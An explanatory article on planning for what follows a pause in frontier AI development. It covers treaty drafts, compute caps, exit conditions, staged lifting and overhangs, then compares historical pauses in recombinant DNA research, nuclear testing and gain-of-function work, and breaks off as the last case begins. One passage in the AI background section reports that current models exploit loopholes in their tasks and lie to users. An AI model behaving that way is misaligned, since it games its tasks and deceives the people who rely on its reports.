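# Planning for the time after a major pause in technology development

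## What does planning for the time after a pause mean?

Planning for the time after a pause means working out in advance what people should do once they have stopped developing a dangerous technology, and if they start again. Scientists and governments have called pauses before, in genetics, nuclear testing, virology and the approval of new crops. Most current writing on the subject is about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some legislators, researchers and campaigners now want to halt its development.

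A decision to halt development does not settle how long the halt lasts, what researchers and governments do in the meantime, who has the authority to end it, or what kind of development follows, if any. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) notes that how a limit on AI ends has received little attention, since early researchers understandably worked on the restrictions themselves. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their drafters mainly provided for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has served its purpose.

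"After a pause" can mean after the pause begins or after it ends. The campaigner Holly Elmore, who supports the PauseAI movement's call for an international treaty, asks what people would do in "Pause World", the years while the pause is in force. Finke is mostly concerned with how governments lift the restrictions and what they should require first. Planning has to cover both periods, because what people learn and build during the pause largely determines whether it can end safely, and under some proposals it could last for decades.

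### What a reader needs to know about AI

Developers produce a modern AI model's behaviour through training, an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model (its weights), rather than by writing it line by line. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this process uses. It matters to anyone designing a halt because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for a halt. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model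 DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is below the training compute of models that companies have already released.

Compute is only a proxy for ability, though. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this trend held through a five-year halt, the number would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, so a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² at the end. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models every year. Finke accepts that a cap on compute would not by itself stop progress. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better algorithms as well, a step they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

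*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because a model's weights come from training, and nobody can write or adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point to current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual tasks. Many AI companies say they want to build systems that surpass people at all intellectual tasks.

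The main argument for a halt is that companies may build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and that people might not be able to recover from a mistake at that level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The worry therefore reaches well beyond campaigners, although that figure does not measure how many respondents would support a pause. More recently, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote that it knows of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Other people want a halt for reasons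 that have little to do with alignment, such as mass unemployment and the use of AI to make biological weapons.

Some people who take these risks seriously still oppose a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, and wants companies to slow down instead. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build the technology safely.

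### The basic terms

A *pause*, also called a "halt" or "moratorium", is a deliberate, collective stop to some or all development of a technology. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would impose one. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train or modify systems at or above 10²⁵ operations during the pause, nor deploy systems they had not yet released. In a slowdown, by contrast, work continues. Amodei, for example, proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Nobody has to decide when to resume work after a slowdown, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the time.

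An *exit condition* is a stated requirement that someone must meet before a pause ends. Under the Sanders bill, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Officials could reach these administrative milestones while alignment remained unsolved, and safety would then depend on how good the rules were. The tens of thousands of people who signed a public statement on superintelligence in late 2025 asked for broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, together with strong public support. That condition is much more demanding, and it is also much harder to tell when anyone has met it.

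*Staged lifting* means ending a pause in steps, with each step waiting until someone has checked the one before. For instance, signatories to a treaty might raise a compute cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations and go no higher until inspectors had examined the resulting models. Finke envisages gradual increases like this. He calls a requirement for raising the cap a *relaxation condition* and a requirement for ending the agreement a *termination condition*.

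An *overhang* is progress in hardware or methods that builds up during a pause and that developers could use all at once when the pause ends. If researchers kept improving their algorithms through a five-year cap on training, the first unrestricted run could use all five years of improvements. The exit condition can make this worse. Finke notes that under a fixed expiry date, developers confident that governments would not renew the agreement could spend the remaining time preparing to expand.

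### Three plans that are easy to confuse

Many documents contain plans for bringing about a pause, running it and handling what comes after, often without clearly separating them. A reader who doesn't separate them can easily think an author has answered a question that the author never answered.

Bringing about a pause takes politics and preparation. MIRI's *Summary* of its own research distinguishes between building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, and deciding to use it. Governments could agree to build the switch while still disagreeing about whether to use it. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their treaty, which starts with transparency measures and builds up to the full agreement. These stages concern how a pause begins, so they are separate from staged lifting, despite the similar name.

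Running a pause means deciding what to forbid and catching those who do it anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's full research agenda, lists unanswered questions of this sort: which activities a short-term pause would prohibit, which existing institutions could oversee it, and how governments should respond, step by step, to a suspected violation. Scher and colleagues make very specific proposals on some of these, such as banning anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips (of the H100 type, worth about $500,000 together in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

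A plan for the time after a pause sets out what the pause is for. It covers the research and institution-building to be done during the ban, the conditions for ending it, and the rules under which development resumes. Most of Elmore's questions about Pause World concern this plan. They include whether alignment is possible at all or AI must stay below some limit forever, what would be a principled basis for that limit, and how society should support people whose labour has lost its value. An enforcement regime could work perfectly for ten years without answering any of these questions.

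The plans constrain each other. A cap on compute is a number, so governments can raise it gradually, and Finke chose this kind of limit partly because it gives a simple model of relaxation. A ban on a field of research has no such number to adjust. Whoever drafts the prohibition therefore partly decides how it can end, perhaps without meaning to.

The Sanders bill's pause on advanced AI has an exit condition, but its ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. After the pause, companies could therefore develop AI again, but not superintelligence. What they could build would depend on how superintelligence is defined, which is disputed. The bill's definition covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across *most* fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering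 humanity. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks, so a system could meet the bill's definition without meeting theirs.

### Forecasts, recommendations and contingency plans

A *scenario* is a step-by-step account of one possible future, written to test decisions and not necessarily to predict. For example, a scenario might describe two governments agreeing to a halt and one of them discovering an undeclared data centre in the third year. Scenarios can serve quite different purposes, which has caused some confusion about the best-known example.

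The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became famous for AI 2027, a forecast of what rapid AI progress might look like. In July 2026 it published a second long scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls this one "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* likewise presents it as a wish list. Critics can therefore fault it for being undesirable or unachievable, but not for failing to come true. Semafor's reviewer made the second criticism, and thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside self-interest.

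A *contingency plan* states who does what if a particular event happens. A hospital can plan for a power cut without thinking one likely or wanting one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If, and only if, the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless, the United States should resume, as slowly as it can without losing its lead, while working to slow China down. This last step is a contingency plan, whereas the pause and the talks are recommended outright. The plan depends on a *signpost*, an observable event chosen in advance that shows which scenario is coming about. Here the signpost is rather vague, since officials could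 argue for a long time over whether a rival "seems determined".

Planners can also write several scenarios without endorsing any. For example, *The future of AI*, by the research institute Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures ranging from a collapse of interest in AI to an explosion in its abilities. Policy-makers are meant to test a proposed policy against each future and keep what works in most of them.

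### Who had published what by December 2026

Government ministries, legislatures, treaty bodies, companies, research institutes and campaigns could all write plans for the time after a pause. Those with the power to carry out a plan have generally written the least about this period.

Among legislators, Sanders and Casar have gone furthest. Their bills were still in committee when they drew renewed attention in the autumn, and Sanders said he would revive them when the new Congress convened in January 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. His principles include human control and independent verification of AI development, but he did not propose a pause, so they do not need to cover how one would end.

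No treaty to halt AI exists, but researchers have drafted terms for one. Scher and colleagues wrote a full agreement and suggested conditions for lifting it, leaving the details open to debate. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. He also urges states to prepare contingency plans for the domestic effects of advanced AI, such as rapid job losses. *AI 2040* is the most detailed account of what governments might do with the years gained.

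The companies write mostly about slower development and conditional progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) insisted that the industry use any time it gains wisely. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four uses he had in mind: better operational safeguards, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. That is close to staged lifting, except that OpenAI does not propose a general stop first, though it did pause some of its own work in September.

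Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. This is a real stop with a stated purpose, but a very small one. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

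## Why prepare before a pause has been agreed?

No government has agreed to a major pause in AI development, so anyone who plans for its aftermath may be preparing for something that never happens. People who plan anyway have five main reasons. Some justify a complete vision of the future, while others justify only a few early decisions or a piece of equipment.

### Crises favour plans that already exist

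The best-known argument for preparing early predates the AI debate. The economist Milton Friedman defended free markets in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), when most intellectuals considered such views eccentric. In a preface added twenty years later, he argued that inertia is so strong, especially in government, that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change. When the crisis comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He concluded that writers like him should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until circumstances force a change.

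Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this to AI. He says the AI Futures Project released Plan A, the path it recommends in *AI 2040*, in Friedman's spirit, and he tells the plan's opponents to think hard about what they expect a government to do instead once a crisis is evident. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, also recalls the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describing Plan A as a floor, meaning a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where the politician expects it to lead and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A.

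In Alexander's paraphrase, the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Friedman's own claim was weaker, and he was modest about his record. His book listed fourteen government activities he considered unjustified. By his count, the United States had eliminated one of them, the peacetime draft, and policy on many of the others had moved further from his principles. Public opinion had shifted his way, but he credited experience rather than books, citing the Vietnam War, inflation, high taxes, and the failures of Russia and China. A plan can therefore go unused for decades, and the people who wrote it can do little to make the opportunity come sooner.

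A more serious problem is that Friedman's explanation of which ideas governments adopt has no bearing on whether those ideas are good. Officials in a hurry could adopt a bad plan as easily as a good one. Critics of Friedman read the passage roughly this way. For instance, *Milton Friedman on the Import of Crises* (2023), a post on an economic sociology website, quotes it and refers readers to the writer Naomi Klein on the role of crises in promoting neoliberal policies. Anyone who accepts Friedman's argument should want plans published well before a crisis, so that critics have time to find mistakes that officials won't have time to look for once it begins.

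### Some choices close before a pause begins

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI divide a halt into a short-term pause, which deals with the immediate danger, and a long-term moratorium, which might last years, decades or even centuries. The United States could perhaps begin the short pause alone, because most frontier development takes place there, but the moratorium would need worldwide enforcement. Barnett and Scher ask which decisions people must make now, or at least before the short pause starts, and which they can put off until after.

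They think the world can mostly leave the question of what to do during the long moratorium to the future, since a short pause would bring much more political will and many more people to work on it. But they worry that a short pause could also make the long moratorium harder to put in place. For example, critical knowledge or AI chips could spread, governments could adopt bad policies and norms, or the public could turn against the idea.

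The first two are very hard to undo. If governments stopped large training runs for a year but let manufacturers go on selling chips to anyone, inspectors would have far more hardware to trace by the end of the year, some of it in small batches, and a long moratorium might no longer be enforceable. By contrast, governments could spend the same year arguing over whether to set up a joint international research project, which Barnett and Scher suggest for the moratorium, and lose little except time. A reasonable reading of their division is that planners should settle in advance whatever nobody could reverse later, which is a much shorter list than everything a pause would require.

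Barnett and Scher raise these points among the agenda's roughly 400 research questions and don't answer them. Their examples also reflect MIRI's hope for a very long halt. Someone who wants development to resume after two years would worry about the opposite mistakes, such as a law with no provision for lifting the ban, or an agency whose budget depends on keeping it. Barnett and Scher do recognise one such danger, that central control of computing power could help a government become authoritarian. They rate the risk of such a bad lock-in under a halt as medium, and the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low. They also list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their favoured course.

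### People want to know where a halt leads

During a pause, investors could lose money, patients might wait longer for treatments, and a government in the lead would give up an advantage. Alexander argues that nobody can regulate AI, or even react to events, without knowing what they are aiming for.

His own case illustrates this fairly well. He writes that he had been close to despair because an unchecked race would probably end in oligarchy or extinction, while trying to prevent technological progress is historically one of the worst possible bets. Plan A reconciled him to a slowdown because in its scenario the delay still leads to great wealth and cures for diseases within about a decade. He thinks it should satisfy people who want faster progress for the same reason.

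One supporter's change of mind is weak evidence, and Alexander offers no polling to show that others would react as he did. A detailed plan for what follows a pause could also lose supporters. A parent worried about jobs, an official worried about biological weapons and a person who objects to superintelligence on principle can all support a ban. They are much less likely to all support Plan A, in which AI systems take control of nuclear weapons around 2040. Campaigners who want a broad coalition might do better to show that several acceptable futures are possible, without choosing one. Even this takes some planning, because critics can ask for an example.

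### A pause might be short

If a pause had no time limit, nobody would need to hurry over how to use it. Alexander gives three reasons to expect one.

Agreements between rivals can break down. The American-Russian arms treaties START and New START together lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

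Cheating is also possible. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, which leaves 1.5% for a secret project. The team calculates that such a project could eventually reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, but that this would take more than a decade.

The last reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving, and at some point a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous model. Inspectors could not police an agreement that anyone could break with a few scattered machines. Alexander concludes that people should have a plan to get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two, which fits the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*.

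Without preparation, people could spend the first year of a pause deciding what to do, which would use up a tenth of a ten-year pause or half of a two-year one. Nobody would know at the outset how long the pause would last, so the first months are the most valuable to plan for, since any pause will include them.

In practice, people would waste less time than this arithmetic suggests. Researchers already working on alignment could continue without waiting for governments to agree on an overall plan. If Barnett and Scher are right that a halt would bring in many more people, a month of planning might also achieve more during the halt than before it. Time would be lost on work that needs a decision first, such as banned experiments that need an exemption. Barnett and Scher would accept a halt lasting centuries, but even they want to know what would help it survive short-term political changes,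 and suggest that it needs to be stronger than the Iran deal.

### Some preparations take years

Lawmakers can draft a ban in weeks, but inspectors would need monitoring equipment that nobody has built yet. Rivals who distrust each other would need to check that declared data centres are doing only what the rules allow, and that nobody is running large undeclared ones. Alexander reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to develop, though he has recommended grants to organisations working on it and so isn't a neutral observer. His estimate covers only the technology, and governments would still have to recruit inspectors and negotiate their access.

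Some of the equipment for verifying a pause looks cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya studies devices that copy the traffic on a network cable so that inspectors can check how a data centre is being used. Taps on the connections between the centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's upfront cost. Traffic within the centre is harder to monitor, and Cankaya expects operators would have to phase in taps there. A government that waited for a treaty before starting this work would save very little money and could lose a year or more.

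Several groups want to start preparing now. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes, among other measures, that a single large project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) include a team dedicated to developing verification technology for possible international agreements, including controls built into chips. The American think tank IFP recommends that companies and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, form a consortium to build prototypes. The consortium would also arrange shared hardware for testing, hold prize competitions and have one fully verifiable data centre built.

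Engineers building equipment for running a pause need at least an outline of how the pause could end, though they don't need a vision of the world in 2040. The way it ends affects what inspectors will have to check. Under a complete ban on large training runs, inspectors only have to detect that one is happening. If governments lift the ban in stages, inspectors must tell a permitted run from a slightly larger one, and then examine the resulting model without exposing the company's secrets. Equipment built only for the ban might be useless at the first stage of lifting, and everyone would then have to wait for engineers to develop something new.

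### Planning for peace from 1939

People have made large-scale plans for an uncertain aftermath before. On 12 September 1939, less than two weeks after Germany invaded Poland, two officers of the Council on Foreign Relations, a private foreign-policy institute in New York, visited the US State Department to offer help. The United States was neutral and would stay out of the war for another two years, but the officers thought the eventual peace settlement would affect it. The department accepted because it was overworked and had no money at hand for more staff, according to the Council's report to its members (Council on Foreign Relations, 1946).

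The Council had in mind the example of its forerunner, the Inquiry, a group of academics who prepared President Woodrow Wilson for the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 (Grose, 2006, *Continuing the Inquiry*). The State Department also set up its own planning committee in December 1939. According to WordDisk's *Advisory Committee on Problems of Foreign Relations*, this was one of many that Secretary of State Cordell Hull would create, reorganise, rename or abolish.

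The Council's War and Peace Studies ran until 1945. About a hundred people took part, working in groups on armaments, economics, politics and territory. A further group, which began in 1941, asked representatives of European nations what they wanted from the peace. The project held 362 meetings and sent 682 documents to the State Department. The Council estimated that members spent more than 21,000 hours in study and discussion, or about ten working years for one person, not counting time spent writing and reading papers. The staff also compiled official texts, because one member remembered how hard it had been to find them in Paris in 1919.

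When the planners started, Germany looked besieged. After it conquered most of the Continent, the groups had to reorient their work towards a possible British defeat, and they had to adjust again when the United States entered the war. The Council concluded that flexibility had been essential. These changes support that conclusion, because a detailed plan for the peace that seemed likely in 1939 would have been useless a year later.

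The Council on Foreign Relations gave one example of a paper that officials used. On 17 March 1940 a group warned that Germany might overrun Denmark and acquire Greenland, which mattered for transatlantic flights and weather forecasting. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had the memorandum in hand, soon called in one of the group's members. Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April, and three days later Roosevelt announced that he was satisfied Greenland belonged to the American continent. An agreement a year later gave the United States the right to build airfields there. This is a strong example of contingency planning, although the Council chose it and conceded that similar ideas might have come from elsewhere. The paper also dealt with a wartime emergency rather than the peace that would follow.

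The people in the groups may have mattered more than the papers they wrote. The State Department set up its own planning division in 1941 and later hired all of the groups' research secretaries to work in it. Several participants went on to advise the American delegation at the San Francisco conference, which founded the United Nations. The Council said that its studies had presumably left them better prepared, but did not claim that they owed these posts to the studies. Outside accounts credit the Council with more influence. The historian Priscilla Roberts considers it instrumental in developing American foreign policy, especially during and after the war. Laurence Shoup and William Minter, in *The Imperial Brain Trust*, agree that it was influential but call its plans a blueprint for global hegemony. Early plans tend to serve whoever had the time and money to write them, which is another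 reason not to assume that a plan is good because it is ready.

During the Second World War, Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, asked his chief economist, Harry Dexter White, to plan post-war economic and financial relations, while John Maynard Keynes drafted a rival plan for Britain. According to an IMF profile (1998), White wanted to avoid repeating the mistakes that followed the First World War and contributed to the depression. In *Overshadowed Founder*, a book review for the IMF's magazine, Ghosh (2022) explains that White also believed the Allies had to design the new monetary system while they were still fighting, and that all of them should take part.

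In 1944, with the war still going on, 44 countries met at Bretton Woods. They adopted what Boughton (2024, *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White*) calls essentially the White plan, which became the blueprint for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Exchange rates would be fixed but adjustable, which Boughton (2006, *American in the Shadows*) attributes mainly to White, and the system would centre on a dollar tied to gold. British and American negotiators had dropped Keynes's proposal for a new international currency before the conference opened. White thought the US Congress would never ratify one, and Ghosh believes he was probably right.

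Keynes and White both had a plan "lying around", in Friedman's phrase, so readiness alone can't explain why White's prevailed. In *Why White, Not Keynes?*, Boughton (2002) points to the superior economic position of the United States and to differences between the two men's views, including White's stronger commitment to a system that included many countries. Drafting early got both plans into the talks between the two governments. After that, it mattered who had power and what a legislature would accept. The same would probably be true of plans for a pause in AI, most of which come from small institutes with neither power nor legislative support. Only part of the chosen design has lasted. The IMF still exists, but the United States ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971.

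The planners of 1939 did not know who would win the war or whether their own country would fight, but they could be sure that it would end and that somebody would have to negotiate what came next. People planning for an AI pause lack this advantage, because the pause may never begin, and if it does, it could lapse without any negotiations at which to present a plan.

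## How did earlier pauses in technology end?

Four earlier pauses are documented well enough to follow from the first halt to the aftermath: the 1974 halt in genetic engineering, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American restrictions on making viruses more dangerous, and the European Union's refusal to approve new genetically modified crops around 2000. In all four, unlike in the treaties Finke reviewed, somebody said early on what should happen before work resumed. The pauses differed much more in how well anyone had prepared for work to resume.

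### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. After a discussion at a 1973 conference, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University.

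The committee replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The deferral would last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they had few data and were judging a potential risk, not a demonstrated one.

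The letter also covered what should follow the pause. The signatories asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop safety procedures and write guidelines. They also wanted an international meeting early the following year, so everyone who joined the pause knew roughly when scientists would review it. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) recall that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many disliked it. Both helped lead the effort, so they are not neutral witnesses.

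About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments after only seven months. By Berg and Singer's own account, there were few data to support a scientifically defensible judgement. Nobody had properly evaluated the hazards, so the participants relied on the other condition for ending the pause, which was having ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

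*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), concluded that most work could proceed behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. For minimal risks, scientists only had to wear a laboratory coat and not eat at the bench. For high risks, they needed air locks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. They could also use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, which Berg and colleagues expected to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Protection would be strictest at the beginning and change as the evidence improved. Some experiments still had to wait, including those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

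This was an early form of staged lifting, and in some ways a good one. The participants did not have to agree on how dangerous the whole field was, because they could allow the less worrying experiments first. But they set no test for moving an experiment from one level to another, and left those decisions to later judgement.

Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference. But NIH did not issue its guidelines until June 1976, sixteen months later. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were by then becoming less effective at restraining scientists. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, although other federal agencies soon adopted them and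 most companies chose to comply.

Fredrickson thinks the guidelines clearly needed revising within six months. They were written mainly by molecular biologists, who had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts knew that *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. A workshop in June 1977 reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH had promised frequent revisions but set no procedure for making them. Fredrickson says the guidelines were practically frozen for two and a half years, until the revised rules took effect in January 1979.

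Meanwhile the argument had spread beyond the scientists who started it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called its own six-month halt to research at the two higher containment levels at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the panelists knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand, and after more than 75 hours of testimony they recommended letting the work go ahead under NIH's guidelines with a few additions. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the proposals included a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete. None of the bills reached the floor of either house. Two lawsuits also sought to stop research. One targeted an experiment meant to measure the risk, and if it had succeeded, NIH would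 have lost some of the evidence it needed to judge whether its rules were too strict.

The 1978 revision finally included a procedure for making further changes. Anyone could propose an amendment, which NIH published at least 30 days before the advisory committee debated it in public. The director then made the final decision. Talbot counts about one revision every three months from then on. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the requirements for some experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the strain altogether.

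David Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become voluntary. Johnson reports that the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. After the seven-month pause, scientists had spent seven years loosening the rules under which they resumed work. In August 2026, fifty years after the first version of the guidelines, NIH proposed a new biosafety policy to replace their successors (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

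By 1995 scientists had carried out millions of experiments, most of the work was unregulated, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health. Because the danger turned out to be very small, this record doesn't show whether containment and gradual relaxation would have worked against a serious one. A much more careless approach might have ended just as well. This makes Asilomar a less proven model for other technologies than people often suppose when they cite it.

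The order of events is not very reassuring either. The 1974 letter had asked for a programme of experiments on the hazards. NIH supported some experiments but did not issue a formal plan until 1979, after it had already lowered many of the requirements. The Asilomar organisers also deliberately left ethical and legal questions off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because they thought it was too early to discuss them. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer discussed gene patents, genetic discrimination and changes to the human germ line as unsettled matters.

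### Nuclear testing

The nuclear test moratorium was an understanding between rivals who expected each other to cheat. According to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned*, some 200 nuclear bombs had been exploded by 1961, most of them in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year once talks on a test ban began. He would then extend the halt one year at a time if an inspection system was working and arms control was progressing satisfactorily. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the American and Soviet suspension from November 1958 to September 1961. Britain also took part.

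Eisenhower's two conditions were harder to meet than the Berg committee's because both depended on the other side's agreement, and the negotiators never met them. According to the JFK Library, the Soviet government feared that inspectors on its territory would discover how far it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first, and that its weapons laboratories would continue their research. The Soviet government had promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. From January 1960, the pause therefore depended on little more than each government continuing to choose not to test.

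On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of atmospheric tests, including a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. The Soviet government blamed Western threats over Berlin and tests by France, which had never joined the moratorium. In the *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Kennedy recalled his negotiator from Geneva and said the United States now had to decide what its own interests required.

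In a record published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA estimated that Soviet officials had probably been preparing the logistics for new nuclear tests since the spring of 1961, and that the heavy build-up in the north had probably not begun before July. He thought it was obvious that weapon designers had been working hard since 1958. If he was right, the Soviet Union needed only a few months of visible preparation to use nearly three years of design work.

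American designers had not stopped working either. Time's *The Atom*, a news report written as the United States prepared to resume atmospheric testing, said that about 30 nuclear weapons had been developed since 1958 and that scientists were anxious to test them fully. Both countries had built up an overhang of designs that had not been fully tested, because the moratorium covered explosions but not design. The Soviet Union had an advantage because its leaders chose when to resume testing and could get their test sites ready for that date.

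Kennedy had been studying whether to resume testing when the Soviet series began. He ordered underground tests on 5 September. The United States carried out the first on 15 September, a small explosion in Nevada that produced no fallout, according to the White House statement that accompanies his order. This response was quick but fell far short of the Soviet series. In the same State Department record, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said it would be hard to test effectively and fast enough underground. The United States would not be ready to test in outer space for another two years. It resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

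In a broadcast the month before, Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists concentrating on an experiment that had no set date and might never take place, or keep large laboratories on full alert in case another country broke an agreement. His government had looked into this and found it impossible. He concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

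The following year the government tried to do something rather like what he had called impossible. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

- a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests
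- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- facilities and staff that could promptly resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better means of detecting violations

Kennedy assured the Senate that he would carry them out, and it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States then kept a base at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific ready for atmospheric tests. This is the clearest contingency plan for a failed pause among the four cases. It addressed the problem of 1961, because underground testing gave scientists real work and removed much of their reason to leave during the pause.

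Nobody knows whether the plan would have worked in an emergency, because the United States never tested in the atmosphere again. Readiness made the treaty acceptable to people who distrusted it, but it also kept the arms race going. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, credits the treaty with an important gain for public health but notes that it made underground tests routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons. France and China ignored the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

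### Gain-of-function research on viruses

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Scientists do this partly to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had made the H5N1 bird-flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The following January, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year.

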